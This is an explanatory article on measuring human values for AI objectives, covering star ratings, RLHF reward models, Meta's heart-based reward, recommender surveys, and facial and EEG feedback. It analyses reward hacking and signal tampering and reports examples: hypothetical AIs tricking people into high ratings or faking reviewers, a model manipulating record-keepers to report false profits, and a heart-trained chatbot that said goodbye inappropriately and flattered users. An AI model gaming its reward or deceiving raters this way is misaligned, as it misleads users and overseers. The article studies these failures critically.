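# Measured stand-ins for human values in AI objectives: verified reviews, biometric satisfaction and how they fail

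## What it means to replace human values with a measurement

Anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide what counts as success for it. The field of AI alignment tries to get this right, so that a system does what people want and not something that only resembles it. One recurring proposal is to measure what people want and make the measurement the goal. The measurement might be customer reviews, customers' satisfaction as estimated from camera images of their faces, or a health figure such as hours of sleep. Some versions accept a rating only after checking that a real person gave it, since programs can leave reviews too.

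These proposals appear under various names in research papers, company products and forum threads. In all of them, a person produces a number, somebody records it, and a system learns to raise it. Each step can fail in a different way.

### Why designers want a number

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, guided by scores. A contributor to the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, a 2022 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a program that has two possible actions, A and B. The program tries each action ten times. A returns ones and twos that add up to 15, and B returns larger numbers that add up to 34. The programmer's one rule is to pick whichever action has the bigger total so far, so the program picks B from then on. The "reward" is only a number, which gives the program no pleasure, and under that rule nothing else separates a good action from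 a bad one. Anything the designer cares about but fails to include in the number has no effect on the choice.

Some tasks have an obvious measure of success. A walking robot can be scored by the distance it covers, and an Atari game has a built-in score. Human values are harder to measure. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently ranks one option above another, and asks what it would take to write them down. A shopper choosing a product may care about its sustainability, safety, looks, price and reliability, the effort of getting it, and whether the seller deserves support. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she would still need a number for elegance and a weight for each criterion, such as whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. She would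 also need a reason to believe that the scores can be added together, since they might interact.

Engineers and economists do make such calculations where the options are few and the quantities have units, like cost or weight. Heylighen grants this, though he thinks the results are seldom better than an experienced expert's judgment. Outside those settings he considers a complete formula impossible, partly because people are unaware of many of the values they act on. Even if values can't be written down in full, a system might still be able to learn them from examples, and Heylighen himself believes that language models absorb many human values from the text they are trained on.

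Heylighen illustrates a badly written goal with King Midas, who took gold as the measure of wealth, wished that everything he touched would turn into it, and forgot about food and his family. Midas's wish covered one variable, gold, and set no limit on it. Heylighen also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom reaching a goal meant keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits.

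Designers can get around the problem of writing values down because people can often judge a result they could never have specified. Teaching material by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compares this to tasting a dish. A diner who cannot cook can still tell whether the food is good, and the cook can learn from the verdict. Reward modelling builds on this idea. People rate a system's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to predict how they would rate a new one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The designer gets a number without having to write the values down, which is most of the appeal of the methods described below.

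The proposals differ mainly in which number they collect. RLHF uses ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs. Review-based schemes use customers' reviews of a service, sometimes only the verified ones. Approval schemes allow a plan to go ahead only when enough people support it. One participant in the *AGI Safety FAQ* thread sketches an AI that explains its plans to the public, gauges the reaction, adds the predicted approval of people it counts as virtuous, and acts once the combined rating passes a threshold. Survey schemes ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Biometric schemes estimate satisfaction from the face, voice, heart rate or brain, and follow an earlier proposal by Bill Hibbard that a superintelligent AI should maximise human happiness. Outcome schemes, including David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal for rewards measured in the world, use quantities such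 as health data.

### Target, proxy, reward

A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Understanding is the target, written V, which is the thing people value and the designer wants more of. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the school sets an exam. The exam mark is a proxy, written U, which is a measurable quantity used in place of the target. If the school then pays teachers a bonus for every point their class gains, the bonus acts as the reward, which in AI is the number that training pushes a system to increase. Designers often use the proxy itself as the reward, but the two can differ. In RLHF, the proxy is people's stated judgments of an output, and the reward is a model's prediction of those judgments.

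Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score high on the proxy. A teacher who spends the whole year drilling students on old exam papers to earn a large bonus applies much more of it than one who only glances at last year's paper. For an AI system, the pressure grows with the number of things it can try and its skill at finding the ones that score high.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It has several variants, which differ in why the measure fails. Heylighen's examples include teaching to the test and judging scientists by how many papers they publish. The number of papers may have been a fair sign of productivity before careers depended on it, but judging scientists by it encourages them to publish redundant, partial or preliminary results, so the count goes up while the average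 paper probably gets worse.

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the reward in a way the designer did not want, whereas Goodhart's law is about the measure itself. A parent in the *AGI Safety FAQ* thread runs a points system for household chores and keeps rewriting the rules, because the children find ways of collecting points that have little to do with what the parents meant. Another contributor imagines an AI that is supposed to finish a video game. Its points rise with its progress until it reaches a spot where it learns to stay and defeat the same enemies for more points.

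Signal tampering means raising the recorded score by acting on the sensor, the record or the channel that delivers the reward. For example, a pupil might get into the school office and change a mark. When an AI system does this to its own reward, it is usually called wireheading. Ajeya Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* gives the example of a model whose task is to maximise quarterly profits. The model might steal money, or it might manipulate whoever keeps the records into reporting profits that the company never made. The theft is reward hacking, because the company does receive the money, while the false accounts are tampering. The two also need different remedies. A better exam makes cramming less useful and a locked office makes marks harder to change, but neither solves the other problem.

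The children with the chore points bear their parents no ill will. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a poorly specified objective can lead to dangerous behaviour without any malevolence in the machine.

### The booking assistant

Take an AI assistant that books hotel rooms. After each stay the guest may leave between one and five stars, and the company trains the assistant to increase

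R = Σ vᵢ × sᵢ

where the sum runs over all reviews, sᵢ is the number of stars in review i, and vᵢ is 1 if the reviewer passed an identity check and 0 otherwise. The target V is that people get stays that suit them, at a fair price, without harm to anybody else. The proxy U is the total of verified stars, and here the reward R is the same quantity.

Suppose verified guests leave reviews of five, four and one stars, and an account that failed the check leaves five stars. Then the reward is R = 5 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 10. The unverified review adds nothing. The one-star review adds 1, so even a furious guest raises the reward, and ten one-star reviews add as much as two five-star reviews. Dividing by the number of verified reviews would fix this, though averages have problems of their own.

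The formula is an illustration, and it is unclear whether anyone has proposed exactly this objective, but similar ones exist. *The Alignment Problem*, by the company Reppo Labs, describes a product called PoHA that pays people to create and evaluate AI outputs. The company says this turns human judgement into a "measurable, network-verified signal", which it calls the foundation of truly aligned AI. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the company too quickly infers a judgement's quality from its source.

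The other related example, from a contributor to the *AGI Safety FAQ* thread, is a warning about an AI that maximises people's self-reported life satisfaction. Such a system might trick people into reporting higher scores. It might also make its own sensors register nonexistent humans who give high scores, or build robots close enough to human that its program counts them as people, and have them give top marks for ever. The term vᵢ seems to address the fake humans, provided that the check is hard to pass, but it doesn't prevent the AI from tricking real ones.

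### Four conditions

A verified review is evidence that the assistant did well only if a person gave it, meant it, and was able to judge how well the assistant did. The reviewers must also represent everyone the bookings affect. Each of the four five-star reviews below fails one of these conditions.

| Who left the five stars | What is wrong | vᵢ | Added to R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A script with no guest behind it | No person gave the rating | 0 | 0 |
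| A guest whom the hotel promised a refund for five stars | She did not mean it | 1 | 5 |
| A guest who never found out that the smoke alarm was dead | He could not judge | 1 | 5 |
| A contented guest whose party kept the street awake | The neighbours have no review to leave | 1 | 5 |

The identity check stops the script. The other three reviews enter the sum at full weight, exactly like an honest and well-informed one.

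Weaker checks establish no more. IBM's *What is CAPTCHA?* describes a CAPTCHA as an automated test that tells humans and computers apart with a challenge that is simple for people and difficult for machines. Older versions asked users to retype distorted text, and newer ones analyse patterns of behaviour. A pass is evidence that a human was at the keyboard, but not of why she chose five stars or what she knew about the hotel. Proof of purchase is a little more useful, because someone who has stayed in a room can judge it better than someone who has not, but requiring it would not have made the guest aware of the smoke alarm.

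It is tempting to think that large numbers take care of bad judgement. They take care of one kind. A contributor to the *AGI Safety FAQ* thread who works on learning from human feedback says that uniformly random mistakes in human answers are not much of a problem, and that the trouble starts when the mistakes lean in a direction the AI does not know about. A rough model of the ratings shows why. Write the stars that guest i gives to hotel h as

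s = q + b + e

where q is what hotel h deserves, b is an error that all guests of hotel h share, and e is guest i's own slip. Over thousands of reviews the slips average out towards zero. The shared error b stays. If b were the same for every hotel it would hardly matter, since the ranking would survive. But some hotels are better than others at hiding a fee or a fault, and for them b is larger. An assistant that compares hotels by their ratings compares q + b, so it will favour a hotel whose faults guests overlook over a slightly better one whose faults they notice. More verified guests only make the estimate of q + b more precise.

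A designer who knew b could subtract it. If she didn't know it, she could accept ratings only from trained inspectors, but the same contributor points out that capable systems already need a lot of expensive feedback, and relying on a small pool of experts would make it more expensive. Using inspectors would also still leave out the neighbours, because the sum includes only people who write reviews. It leaves out a cleaner on a worse shift and a guest who left in disgust and didn't bother to write a review for the same reason.

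### Two meanings of "biometric"

Some proposals use biometric data to make ratings more trustworthy. The phrase "biometric-verified satisfaction" can refer to biometric identification or to a biometric satisfaction signal. Biometric identification uses the body to show who someone is, or that they are a distinct person. Fingerprint and iris scans do this, and some forms of proof of personhood (evidence that an account belongs to one real person who holds no other) may do so too. A biometric satisfaction signal uses the body to estimate how someone feels, from a smile, a tone of voice, a pulse or a pattern of brain activity.

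In the booking formula, identification determines vᵢ, and a satisfaction signal replaces sᵢ. A camera at the hotel door could do both, by matching the guest's face to a passport photograph and then scoring the guest's expression. Accurate matching is no evidence that the expression score reflects the guest's opinion of the stay. To assess a claim of "biometrically verified" satisfaction, a reader therefore needs to know whether the biometric data is used for vᵢ, sᵢ or both.

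Biometric satisfaction signals seem to address a problem that verifying who wrote a review does not, which is that a guest can give five stars without meaning it. This assumes that a pulse is harder to fake than a click. Even if it is, a guest may be relaxed in a home with a dead smoke alarm, and her pulse doesn't measure how her stay affects the neighbours.

A participant in the *AGI Safety FAQ* thread suggests a more extreme version of the idea, in which a machine connected to a person's nervous system alters the settings slightly, the person says whether the change was good or bad, and the process repeats many times. The reply is that this captures only short-term effects, while any such change may have later consequences and affect other people. People also understand their own wants too poorly for anyone to extrapolate from their answers to situations they have never been in. Finally,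 the machine has altered the person giving the verdict, and the original person may see no reason to care what that altered self approves of. This last objection also applies to an ordinary star rating if the assistant can influence what a guest expects or wants before asking how the stay went.

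## How ratings and reviews become an AI's objective

The booking assistant could add up its stars because every stay that counted toward its score came with a review. A chatbot in training produces far more replies than anyone could read, so in RLHF people judge only a small share of them, and the reward model predicts how people would judge the rest.

### From judgements to a score

People can rate a reply with stars, with a thumb up or down, or by choosing the better of two replies. Developers of language models mostly use comparisons, which don't require a scale. Two guests who liked a hotel equally may give it different star ratings, but each can say which of two hotels they liked more. However, a comparison doesn't show whether both replies were terrible or both were excellent. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024)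 call pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback, since people can also demonstrate a task or correct a mistake.

The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers with people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

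Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual measure of error is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the error is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when she picks B, so surprising choices move the scores most. If three in four raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

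The formula assumes that all replies to a prompt can be placed on a single scale. Suppose three raters in four prefer A to B, and three in four prefer B to C. The two score gaps add up to 2.2, so the model predicts that A beats C nine times in ten, even if nobody has ever compared them. Real preferences may not be this consistent, and Metz and colleagues note that where judgements are subjective and possibly inconsistent, there may be no true reward function.

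The formula also gives the same result whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. Seventy-five people who always want the short answer and twenty-five who always want the long one produce the same gap as a hundred people who each pick the short one three times out of four. If developers train a chatbot hard on that gap, it will give everybody the short answer.

Thumbs need no second reply. The developers can use P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) and fit it in the same way.

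### Training against the score

Next, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is the chatbot before this training. E is the average over prompts and over the replies that π gives to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those replies. It is zero if the chatbot hasn't changed, and it grows as the chatbot comes to favour replies that used to be rare. β sets how strongly the objective penalises the chatbot for moving away from π₀.

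Suppose that the starting model answers a certain prompt plainly nine times in ten and gushes one time in ten, and that the reward model scores the gushing reply one point higher. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. The share of gushing replies rises from 10% to 23% with β = 1, to 45% with β = 0.5, and to 94% with β = 0.2. The ratings are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from β, which the raters did not choose.

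Developers want the penalty because the reward model learned from replies like the starting model's. For replies unlike those, its scores are guesses, and if training pushes far enough, real quality tends to fall while the score keeps rising. But the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it slows a real improvement as much as an exploit that moves the model equally far.

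### A reward made of hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, applied this method to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, using judgements that ordinary users had already given for free. Users can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about one message in a thousand receives one.

The team chose hearts partly because they were more strongly associated with users returning than thumbs-up were. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots may well both give hearts and return.

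The team trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million past replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. A tenth of those replies had hearts, which is well above the natural rate, at which 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages to collect. A reply without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user hated it or just left without reacting.

In a first test across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, nobody had directly optimised those versions for hearts, so the result is weak evidence about how the score behaves under optimisation.

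The team then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), as scored by reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements. At each step the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drift. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

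| Version | Weight on hearts | Heart rate against baseline | Helpfulness score against baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts for both versions.

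The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. A warm farewell in those conversations was a sign that things had gone well, but the aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished the user a fantastic day and repeatedly said "bye".

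P[Love] also gave justified refusals low scores, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. For the goodbyes, they suggest counting hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, but they had not tried it. Giving hearts less weight did work, since the moderate version showed no repeated farewells. That remedy depends on someone reading the replies and noticing the problem. General flattery is harder to notice than a repeated "bye", as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

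### Paid raters or ordinary users

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score, at least for the version that produced the 28% gain. But the helpfulness score also predicts human judgement, so the experiment compared annotators' preferences with users'. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities, so some of the lost "helpfulness" may never have mattered to users. This is a reasonable defence of the model's cheerful tone, but not of its saying goodbye in response to gibberish.

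A heart from a user costs the company almost nothing, while an annotator has to be paid for every comparison. There are also far more users than annotators, although most users leave no feedback. An annotator can take time over two replies, check a claim and follow written guidelines. A user taps the heart in passing, but she knows what she was trying to do and sometimes whether the advice worked, while an annotator reading her conversation has to guess.

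In 2022 Edwin Chen, who had worked at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, argued that platforms should ask people to rate content instead of counting their clicks. He had a commercial interest in this, having founded Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, he recalls that optimising for watch time at YouTube led to needlessly long videos, and that optimising for favourites and replies at Twitter brought toxic posts to the top of the feed.

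His full essay, on the Surge AI blog, starts from the principle that Facebook should help people feel closer to friends and family. To choose between two ranking algorithms, the company would show 1,000 raters the top five posts under each and ask, on a scale from one to five, whether each post made them feel closer. It would then use the algorithm with the higher ratings. In a small trial, 100 Surge AI raters judged their own feeds, and Facebook averaged 0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2.

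The trial's individual examples support the use of ratings more strongly than its average result does. One rater gave the top mark to a post about a friend's breast cancer treatment because it was a reminder of how strong the friend was and of the good man supporting her. Another rater, who had survived a stroke and used a wheelchair, gave the bottom mark to a dark joke from a friend of many years. A rule that promotes happy news and demotes posts about illness would misrank the first post, and no rule about wording can predict how a particular reader will take the joke. The raters could judge both posts without defining closeness. Ratings can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write down, which is the main reason to use them despite their faults.

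Chen nevertheless prefers trained raters to users. He writes that users are busy, ignore surveys, and can't be expected to study 50 pages of guidelines on whether a pet counts as family. Those who do answer are an unrepresentative sample. He says he often saw user satisfaction rise in surveys after teams deliberately made a recommender worse, though he gives no figures. He concedes that paid raters may not resemble the users but thinks calibration can often correct for this.

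His own examples weaken his argument here, because they depend on the raters knowing the people whose posts they judged. A trained stranger could not have told that the cancer post was a happy one. Trained raters are more useful where a user's feelings are poor evidence, such as when judging whether a medical claim is true.

### Satisfaction surveys in recommender systems

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by YouTube's vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, describes how the system changed. YouTube at first ranked videos by popularity and later relied on clicks, until it noticed in 2011 that people clicked on videos they didn't go on to watch. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights would click through one video after another of somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell by 20%.

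Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people regret some of the hours they spend watching. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and YouTube tests it on real answers held out of its training. A reward model is built in the same way, but it predicts people's ratings of an AI's replies instead of videos.

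YouTube doesn't trust these ratings for news and information. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics, evaluators follow public guidelines to judge how authoritative a video is, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. The resulting scores can take precedence over viewers' satisfaction.

YouTube still uses the older signals alongside the surveys. A current YouTube help page gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as a goal and lists survey responses with viewing time, likes, comments and shares. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in an interview with the company's own channel that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, he added that the weight of each signal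 varies between people and, for the same person, over time. He gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the surveys get.

According to Chen, Facebook switched in 2018 to maximising "meaningful social interactions", which in effect meant comments, likes and shares among friends and family. Angry exchanges between relatives therefore counted as successes, and the feed came to provoke more of them.

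Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a later attempt for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate, from one to five, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that its older rules had identified. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that users said matched their interests, up from 45.4%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

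This is good evidence that surveys add information, since they improved the ratings without reducing engagement. But the survey score is only one input to the ranking and gives a well-matched video a "modest boost". The small model also takes the main system's existing predictions as its inputs, so if a user never answers a survey, her satisfaction is estimated largely from predictions of what she will watch and like.

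The wording of the question matters too. In *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested three questions in 18 countries. They asked 58,872 respondents whether a video matched their interests, 76,263 whether it was worth their time, and 63,708 how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the question about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day. That is unsurprising, and a strange reason to prefer the question if the goal is to learn what people value, since someone can expect to return to a feed she wishes she could leave. Answers about returning also differed from answers about whether a video was worth people's time, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and only 0.51 for videos on subjects such as celebrities and fashion.

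### Engagement against stated preferences

These surveys are necessary because people don't engage only with what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared engagement with values on X, formerly Twitter. They surveyed 715 users on a standard list of 19 values and scored the posts in each user's feeds against the answers, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. People reply to what annoys them, and the algorithm then shows them more of it. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, who replied to such posts more, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

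In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) took the top ten tweets from each of 806 users' engagement-ranked timelines and mixed them with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm chose were also much angrier. Engagement therefore has some value as a proxy for what users want, but it fails most where anger leads people to click.

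The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. The new timeline was happier and less partisan, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which made the feed more one-sided. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues caution that the pool of tweets was small and that an engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose.

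The preferences people state also depend on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline 29% of the time. Those who used a structured manual process were almost evenly split, preferring their own feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%.

A field experiment on the social network Bluesky used weekly surveys to check the effects of different feeds, not as an objective for the algorithms to optimize. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. In the third, the researchers chose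 to demote toxic posts and people who post constantly. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the feed that demoted toxic posts reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

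## Reading satisfaction from faces, bodies and brain signals

Likes, star ratings and surveys depend on people stopping to respond, and most don't. People's faces and bodies react without being asked. A guest may frown when she opens the door of a bad hotel room but never write a review. A camera that caught the frown would still give the booking assistant feedback on her stay. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback, and several groups have turned them into rewards for learning systems, mostly in games and simple robot tasks.

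### From a reaction to a reward

A sensor, such as a camera pointed at the face or electrodes on the scalp, first records the reaction. Software then reduces the recording to features, such as how far the corners of the mouth have risen. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, uses these features to estimate how likely the person is to be, say, pleased. Finally, a formula turns the estimate into a single number, the reward. If the classifier gives a guest a 70% chance of being pleased and a 30% chance of being displeased, and the designer counts these as +1 and −1, the reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

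The classifier learns from labelled examples, but nobody can label a video with how satisfied the person was. Researchers instead use something they can record, such as which button the person pressed or how much money she had just won. A classifier that is 70% accurate therefore predicts the button or the money correctly 70% of the time, and that figure doesn't measure how closely either one tracks satisfaction.

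One reason to read satisfaction from faces and brain signals is that people tire of giving feedback. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had museum visitors train a game character by pressing keys, and the visitors pressed often at first but far less later on. Pressing keys is also too slow for some tasks. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) asked anonymous online workers to mark every move of an agent in a maze as right or wrong. Even in trials where they marked at least half the moves, the workers caught only 53% of the wrong moves when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and 22% when it moved every half second. Brain signals did better, but that may be because the volunteers who wore the electrodes paid more attention than the online workers.

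Involuntary reactions also seem harder to fake than a click. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes the brain's response to an error as automatic, so a person doesn't decide whether to give it. People have more control over their faces, and the museum experiment shows how readily they use that control.

### Training Mario with a smile

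At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes each training a character in a version of Super Mario Bros. They used TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour (+1) and another for bad (−1). As it plays, the agent builds a small reward model that predicts the feedback for each action, and it takes the action with the best prediction. Li and colleagues had usable data from 498 of the visitors.

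About half of these visitors were told that their happy and sad expressions would also train Mario. In fact, only the keys did, because reading faces live in a museum was too difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked them against relatives or friends training their own Marios in the same room.

The instruction changed people's facial movements. A program tracked 512 points on each face from one second before every keypress to one second after. It measured more mouth movement among visitors who thought their expressions counted, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. The leaderboard had at least as large an effect, increasing movement across almost the whole face.

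The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from those two seconds of video which key the visitor had pressed. They tested it only on people who were not in the training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| What visitors experienced | Usable participants | Keypresses predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told that their faces counted | 100 | 70% |
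| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Told that their faces counted, and leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

The classifier did better when visitors believed that their expressions mattered, both with and without a leaderboard. They were partly using their faces to control the game deliberately. That is a good way to give feedback, but it undermines the idea that expressions are hard to fake, because someone who will exaggerate a smile to help Mario can also do it to get a hotel refund.

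Li and colleagues tested facial feedback only after the live sessions, by replaying the recordings with the classifier's guess in place of each keypress. In three of the four groups, the resulting agent did only slightly better than one trained on random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for an agent trained on the true keypresses, reduced to positive or negative. Finishing a level is worth 100 points. The replay also used the classifier only when the visitor had pressed a key, so it never had to detect whether a smile was a response to Mario.

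Scores fell partway through training even with real keypresses. The researchers attribute this to visitors who first taught Mario to run right, which finishes the level, and then started on more complicated behaviour such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing. If so, part of the drop came from trainers who wanted behaviour the game's score didn't count.

### Watching people who were only watching

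Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to keep participants from posing by telling them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, not how the recordings would be used. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer's pay depended on the taxi's total, which gave them a reason to care how it did. The points also served as labels for the video, so footage from around a collision with a parked car became an example of a −5 reaction.

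Before building a classifier, six of the researchers tried to rank the game's three objects by value themselves, by watching the viewers' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guesses. The six averaged 0.21, with only one, at 0.57, clearly better than chance and one below zero. Even people who designed the experiment had trouble telling from a face whether its owner had just won or lost money, so a hotel camera will probably be unreliable too.

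The classifier used software that measures head position and facial muscle movements in each frame. It considered video from before and after each event, since people react late and sometimes in anticipation. On recordings it had not trained on, from the same 17 people, it ranked the objects better than chance. Cui and colleagues then used it to steer a taxi live while ten new people watched. In nine sessions, the taxi earned more than a randomly driven one would. In seven, the agent ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best driving. This is encouraging, but random driving is easy to beat, and three objects can only be ranked in six ways.

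More encouragingly, the classifier, which had learned only from reactions to the taxi, also worked on a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. When the researchers averaged the classifier's scores across viewers, its ranking of eight arm movements had a tau of 0.70 with the true ranking. Facial reactions to things going well or badly must therefore have something in common across the two tasks, at least for these people.

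Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that their viewers had nothing else to attend to while watching the agent. They also warn that people who learn that a system adapts to their reactions may change them on purpose, as the museum visitors did.

### The brain's response to a mistake

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices a mistake, whether her own or a machine's, the signal dips within a fraction of a second. Researchers call this dip an error-related potential. A single recording is noisy, so a trained decoder estimates the probability that the dip occurred.

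The dip marks something the viewer took for a mistake, but it doesn't measure whether she approves of the outcome. Someone watching an assistant book a hotel may show no error response because every step looks sensible, and then hate the hotel. She may also show an error response to a correct step because she misread the price.

Xu and colleagues recorded people watching an agent play three simple games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding its way through a maze. They report recruiting five people, although their breakdown of accuracy by person lists twelve. Given one wrong move and one right move, the decoder rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 89% of the time in the maze, 83% in the egg game and 77% in the cursor game. A decoder trained only on the egg game scored 81% in the maze. Transfer between games matters because a system learning a new task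 can't rely on labelled errors from that task.

The researchers first subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the decoder detected an error response in a person's brain signals. The person had to watch every training move, about 2,070 on average. In a second version, people watched up to 20 recorded games beforehand, and a model extended their responses to situations they hadn't seen. Each person watched about 506 moves, and the agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals.

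The extra reward in this second version also faded during training. Its weight was 3 × exp(−e/80), where e is the number of games played, so it fell from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.07 after 300. By then the agent was learning almost entirely from the maze's own reward for getting out. The brain signal helped the agent find a goal the designers had already specified, which is much easier than supplying the goal.

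The decoder also did better when the agent moved to a wrong square (77%) than when it wrongly stayed put (72%). Many of an assistant's failures are also failures to act, such as not mentioning a fee.

Most earlier work treated the error response as a yes-or-no event. Kim and colleagues use it as graded feedback:

r = 1 − p

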